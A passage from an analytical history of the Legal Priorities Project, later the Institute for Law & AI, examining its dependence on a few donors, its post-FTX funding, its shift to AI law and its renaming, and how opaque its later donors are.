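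The Fund may not have got much from the contest. LPP listed it among its issues and mistakes for the year because problems with timing and coordination meant the results might not have the impact LPP had expected.

After the collapse, LPP planned to concentrate even more on existential risk. This is some evidence that FTX had not been steering it, since otherwise one might expect that interest to fade once the money stopped. The plan shows that LPP's members believed in the work, but not that they were independent of donors in general, because the remaining donors mostly held the same beliefs.

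### Too few donors

LPP largely conceded the third complaint. In its report on 2022, it said that it had relied primarily on large grant-makers in the effective altruism community, "some of which have scaled down their grantmaking recently". If this was meant to include the FTX Future Fund, it was an understatement, because the fund no longer existed. LPP wanted to avoid depending on a handful of donors, or even a single one, but thought this was difficult almost by definition for anyone working on neglected topics.

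That defence has some merit, because if many foundations already wanted to pay for legal work on existential risk, the subject would not be neglected and LPP would have less reason to exist. But any organisation that only a few rich people find convincing could defend itself the same way. Lawyers acting for people in the far future cannot take instructions from them, so they need other ways to find out when they are wrong, such as having to persuade donors with different views.

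LPP had little practice at that. From its founding to the end of 2022, it applied for 14 grants. Donors approved ten in full and three in part, and the last was still pending. Good proposals only partly explain such a high success rate for a new organisation, because LPP was mostly applying to people who already agreed with it. By comparison, the Future Fund's 2022 open call funded about 4% of more than 1,700 applications, although proposals close to the Fund's top priorities did much better.

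After the collapse, LPP aimed to raise at least $1.1 million in 2023 to keep operating at the same level. It received $870,664 in contributions that year, about 40% less than in 2022. It also earned $92,650 from services, its first reported income of this kind, which is consistent with the plan in its report to consider selling research. The total fell short of the target, but LPP could draw on its reserves, so it did not have to shrink much.

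Income recovered strongly in 2024, when contributions reached $7.7 million, but the donors became harder to identify. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc* lists a payment of $4,974,689 that year from the National Philanthropic Trust, about 65% of all contributions. The Trust manages accounts for other people, who recommend where their money should go and can remain anonymous. The payment could have come from one large donor or several smaller ones. LPP's tax return does not show which, because the public copy withholds donors' names.

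Grantable lists no FTX entity among LPP's donors, but this is weak evidence that FTX never paid. The list comes from other organisations' tax filings and has large gaps. It includes only $10,996 for 2022, less than 1% of what LPP received that year, and omits Jaan Tallinn's 2021 gift.

The list also omits a $170,000 grant that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with roots in effective altruism (now Coefficient Giving), recommended for LPP's general support. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* dates the grant to June 2023, about seven months after the collapse. It equaled about a fifth of LPP's contributions that year, but only about an eighth of what the Future Fund had awarded. Open Philanthropy described LPP's work as legal research "intended to reduce existential risks from artificial intelligence and biosecurity threats" and did not mention longtermism or future generations.

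## The turn to AI, the new name and how it was read (2023–2026)

LPP was already moving most of its research to artificial intelligence by June 2023, when Open Philanthropy made that grant. By February 2024 it was calling itself the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). It may have changed its name because its research had changed, or to put some distance between itself and longtermism after the FTX scandal.

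### Why the research changed

In its May 2023 report, the Legal Priorities Project said that its shift towards AI had started in 2022 and would go further in 2023. One reason was that it now expected transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) much sooner than it had two and a half years earlier.

The shorter timetable affected how LPP worked as well as what it worked on. Its surveys of law professors had been part of a strategy that assumed there was time to build an academic field. LPP now preferred to write reports that policymakers could use quickly, rather than articles for academic journals. It also reasoned that if powerful AI came soon, an American company would probably build it, so it turned towards American law.

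LPP had other reasons to turn to AI. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, legal academics and policymakers took AI more seriously, and researchers were starting to agree on useful measures such as safety tests. LPP also thought it had already made most of its case for protecting future generations. That was a generous view of its success. LPP could point to some influence on the Maastricht Principles, a document on the human rights of future generations, and to some sympathetic survey answers, but these fall far short of protection that a court would enforce.

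The last reason was the wariness towards longtermism that LPP had noticed since FTX failed in November 2022. The collapse probably didn't start the shift to AI, because LPP had advertised senior research posts early that year, and the one person it hired, Matthijs Maas, became its senior research fellow in law and AI.

LPP continued to use longtermist reasoning after it turned to AI. In the same report, it proposed judging a law mainly by its effect on a few extremely important cases, which it called the "Most Important Case Hypothesis". For example, a liability rule might work well in thousands of ordinary lawsuits and still score badly if it did nothing to prevent one AI catastrophe. LPP said in a footnote that at this stage it was concerned only with which laws would be good "from a longtermist perspective". It treated how best to argue for them in practice as a separate question, and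 cited two researchers, Thornley and Shulman, who recommend appealing to conventional cost-benefit analysis.

A critic could fairly cite that footnote against LPP, which was choosing laws for one reason and considering defending them with another. Lawyers often do this, and a sound conventional argument is no worse because a longtermist makes it. But the footnote also makes LawAI's later silence about longtermism weak evidence that its members stopped believing in it.

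### When the name changed, and why

The organisation was still using its old name on 8 November 2023, when Mackenzie Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, advised senators on liability for harm caused by AI. In an EA Forum post on 28 November, Maas announced three AI reports and linked to LPP's old website. The first known use of the new name is from 7 February 2024, when LawAI, "formerly the Legal Priorities Project", advertised a summer fellowship on the EA Forum. The change therefore became public in the ten weeks between those two posts, unless LPP was slow to update its links. LawAI's list of publications from that period includes no announcement of the change. The registered name was still Legal Priorities Inc in the tax return for 2024.

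LawAI gives a short, undated explanation of the change in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. After looking at problems from pandemics to institutional design, its members "became convinced that AI represented the highest-priority legal challenge of our time". They also saw a lack of rigorous legal research on AI, so they decided to work only on AI and "evolve into LawAI". LawAI does not mention FTX or LawAI's reputation in this explanation.

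The change in research explains the new name well. "Legal Priorities Project" was no longer a very accurate name once LPP had settled on a single priority. Its summer 2023 fellowship was already only about AI, and so was everything it listed as published between that September and the following August. Early in 2023, LPP held a "Law & Longtermism" dinner for people attending EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference, in the San Francisco Bay Area. For EA Global in Boston later that year, LPP's profile on the EA Forum lists a "Law & AI" dinner. LPP had no need to hide longtermism from those guests, so the simplest explanation is that it now wanted to talk about AI.

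The research is a less convincing explanation for a change in LPP's wording, since an institute that works only on AI can still say that it wants to prevent human extinction. *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* described research on how law could help "mitigate existential risks from artificial intelligence". LawAI's 2024 advertisement offered the same $10,000 for the same 8 to 12 weeks, but it referred to "risks from transformative artificial intelligence" and never used the word "existential". Wariness among academics and officials is a plausible reason for the milder language, since LPP had complained of this wariness only months before. LawAI may also have wanted applicants who cared about AI risks that fall well short of extinction.

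Changing its name was a poor way for LPP to hide its past, if that was the aim. The old name contained neither "longtermism" nor "effective altruism", and LawAI gave both names together on the effective altruism movement's own forum.

Both explanations could be true. LPP gave the wariness since FTX as one of its reasons for changing its research, so the scandal may have influenced the new name even if LPP chose it just to match the research. Only LPP's internal discussions could show how much, and they are not public.

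### What LawAI leaves out of its history

In an early profile on Idealist, a non-profit recruitment site, LPP described its mission as legal research that "tackles the world's most pressing problems", which "currently leads us to focus on the protection of future generations". In its report on 2022, LPP said it aimed to mitigate existential risk and promote the flourishing of future generations. LawAI now gives its aims as "security, welfare, and the rule of law" as AI develops.

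The word "currently" in the first version helps LawAI's case. LPP had presented its focus on future generations as the conclusion it had reached at the time using its method, and according to Bliss, the same method led it from pandemics to AI. The new mission is also much less controversial, since hardly anyone objects to security, welfare and the rule of law. Someone who cared only about people alive today could support most of LawAI's work on, say, liability for AI accidents.

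On its website, LawAI traces its roots to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Winter and Martínez met and launched LPP with help from two others. It does not mention the effective altruism group in which the idea arose a year earlier, longtermism, future generations or any of LPP's early funders. The founders' philosophy explains why a few lawyers went looking for the world's highest-priority legal problem. LawAI need not set out that philosophy on its website, but an official who takes its advice might reasonably want to know about it.

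A little of the old vocabulary remains. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) uses "existential risk" in the profile of a former fellow, an economist who studies it. In the same report Winter, still the director, writes that legal decisions in the coming years will "plausibly shape humanity's trajectory for decades to come", whereas longtermists normally speak of centuries or more.

The organisation's entry in the EA Forum's wiki changed in a similar way. In July 2022 it listed nearly $1.2 million in funding for LPP from the FTX Future Fund and smaller sums from two other funders. By August 2024 those figures were gone, although the entry still mentioned existential risk and the Harvard group. A later version omits both and opens with LawAI's description of itself, word for word. The forum's users can edit such entries, so these changes do not show that LawAI removed anything.

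Nobody seems to have published a reaction to the new name. Both comments under the February 2024 advertisement are about the fellowship. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommends LawAI in *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* without discussing the old name or longtermism. It praises LawAI for filling a "neglected niche" in AI policy, and neglectedness was one of LPP's three criteria for choosing causes.

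### Growth and donors

LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, more than four times what LPP spent in 2022. Its staff grew from 20 to 28 during the year, and LawAI expected to grow by half in each of the next two years, which would bring it to about 63 people by the end of 2027. If spending rose in proportion, LawAI would need more than $11 million a year.

Almost all of that would have to come from donors. LawAI earned $151,273 from services in 2024, about 2% of its income, according to ProPublica's data. It ended that year with net assets of $6.0 million, enough for about 14 months at its 2025 rate of spending. LawAI's annual report does not give its income for 2025.

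The table compares Grantable's list of payments for 2024 with the $7.7 million in contributions that LawAI reported. The match is approximate because funders' accounting years may differ from LawAI's.

| Source | Amount | Share of 2024 contributions |
|---|---|---|
| National Philanthropic Trust | $4,974,689 | 65% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $245,000 | 3% |
| Good Ventures | $75,000 | 1% |
| Future of Life Institute | $15,000 | 0.2% |
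| No funder listed | $2,391,852 | 31% |

Vanguard Charitable and the National Philanthropic Trust manage accounts for donors who can stay anonymous, so the public can trace only about 1% of the money to its original source. Good Ventures, which paid for a summer fellowship, funds most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, and the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Both fit the old pattern of support from people worried about existential risk, but together they gave $90,000, which is far too little to indicate who gave the rest.

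LawAI describes its supporters as "a diverse group of organizations and individuals" and says it wants to remain independent of "commercial or political influences". It names no donors in its annual report or on its donations page, so outsiders cannot check whether this group is any more diverse than LPP's early donors were.

LawAI has made firmer promises to one group of employees. In 2026 it advertised two-year fellowships, at $130,000 a year, for people who want to become American law professors. It promised that outside funders would not choose the fellows, direct their research or veto it. Fellows may publish without LawAI's approval and may criticise LawAI and its funders. In a footnote, LawAI disclosed that some employees have donated to it and may influence hiring.

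These are good rules, and they answer the crudest worry about donors, that they dictate conclusions. But they cover only the fellows, and LawAI hasn't published a similar policy for its other researchers. Donors also have less need to interfere if LawAI already hires people who share its outlook. It selects fellows partly by whether their research interests are relevant to changes as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Someone who thought AI would matter much less would probably struggle to get in, however much freedom fellows have once selected.

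Who funds LawAI has become more important as its influence has grown. Winter advised the European AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI law, on the safety chapter of a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Two former LawAI scholars joined that office in 2025, and two more had accepted jobs there for 2026. In Washington, LawAI briefed congressional staff on a proposed ban on state AI laws. None of this is improper, but an organization that advises rule-makers so closely should expect questions about its donors.

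### The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism

In September 2026 several senior American officials attacked effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, an under secretary, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026) interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. They also call the movement an easy target because its members are mostly left-leaning, white, male and highly educated.

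Scholars such as Cremer and Kemp had also complained about a narrow membership, but they wanted more democratic control over decisions about catastrophic risk. The officials were defending an administration that wanted to prevent AI regulation, so someone can accept the scholars' criticism and entirely reject the officials'.

None of the officials' statements quoted here mentions LawAI, and no attack on it by the administration was publicly known by December 2026. Hegseth's complaint fits an AI company that sells to the military much better than a legal think tank. LawAI had given the administration some reason for irritation in November 2025, when it published doubts about the legal basis of a leaked executive order against state AI laws. But it was not a fierce opponent, since one of its researchers, Charlie Bullock, argued that Congress should override some narrow kinds of state law in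 exchange for real federal rules. LawAI also says it works with people across political lines and belongs to no party.

The attacks came more than two and a half years after LPP changed its name, so they cannot have prompted the change. There is also no sign that the new name protected it, because the officials may never have thought about so small an organisation. An official who looked it up could find the Harvard effective altruism group and the Open Philanthropy grant in a few minutes.
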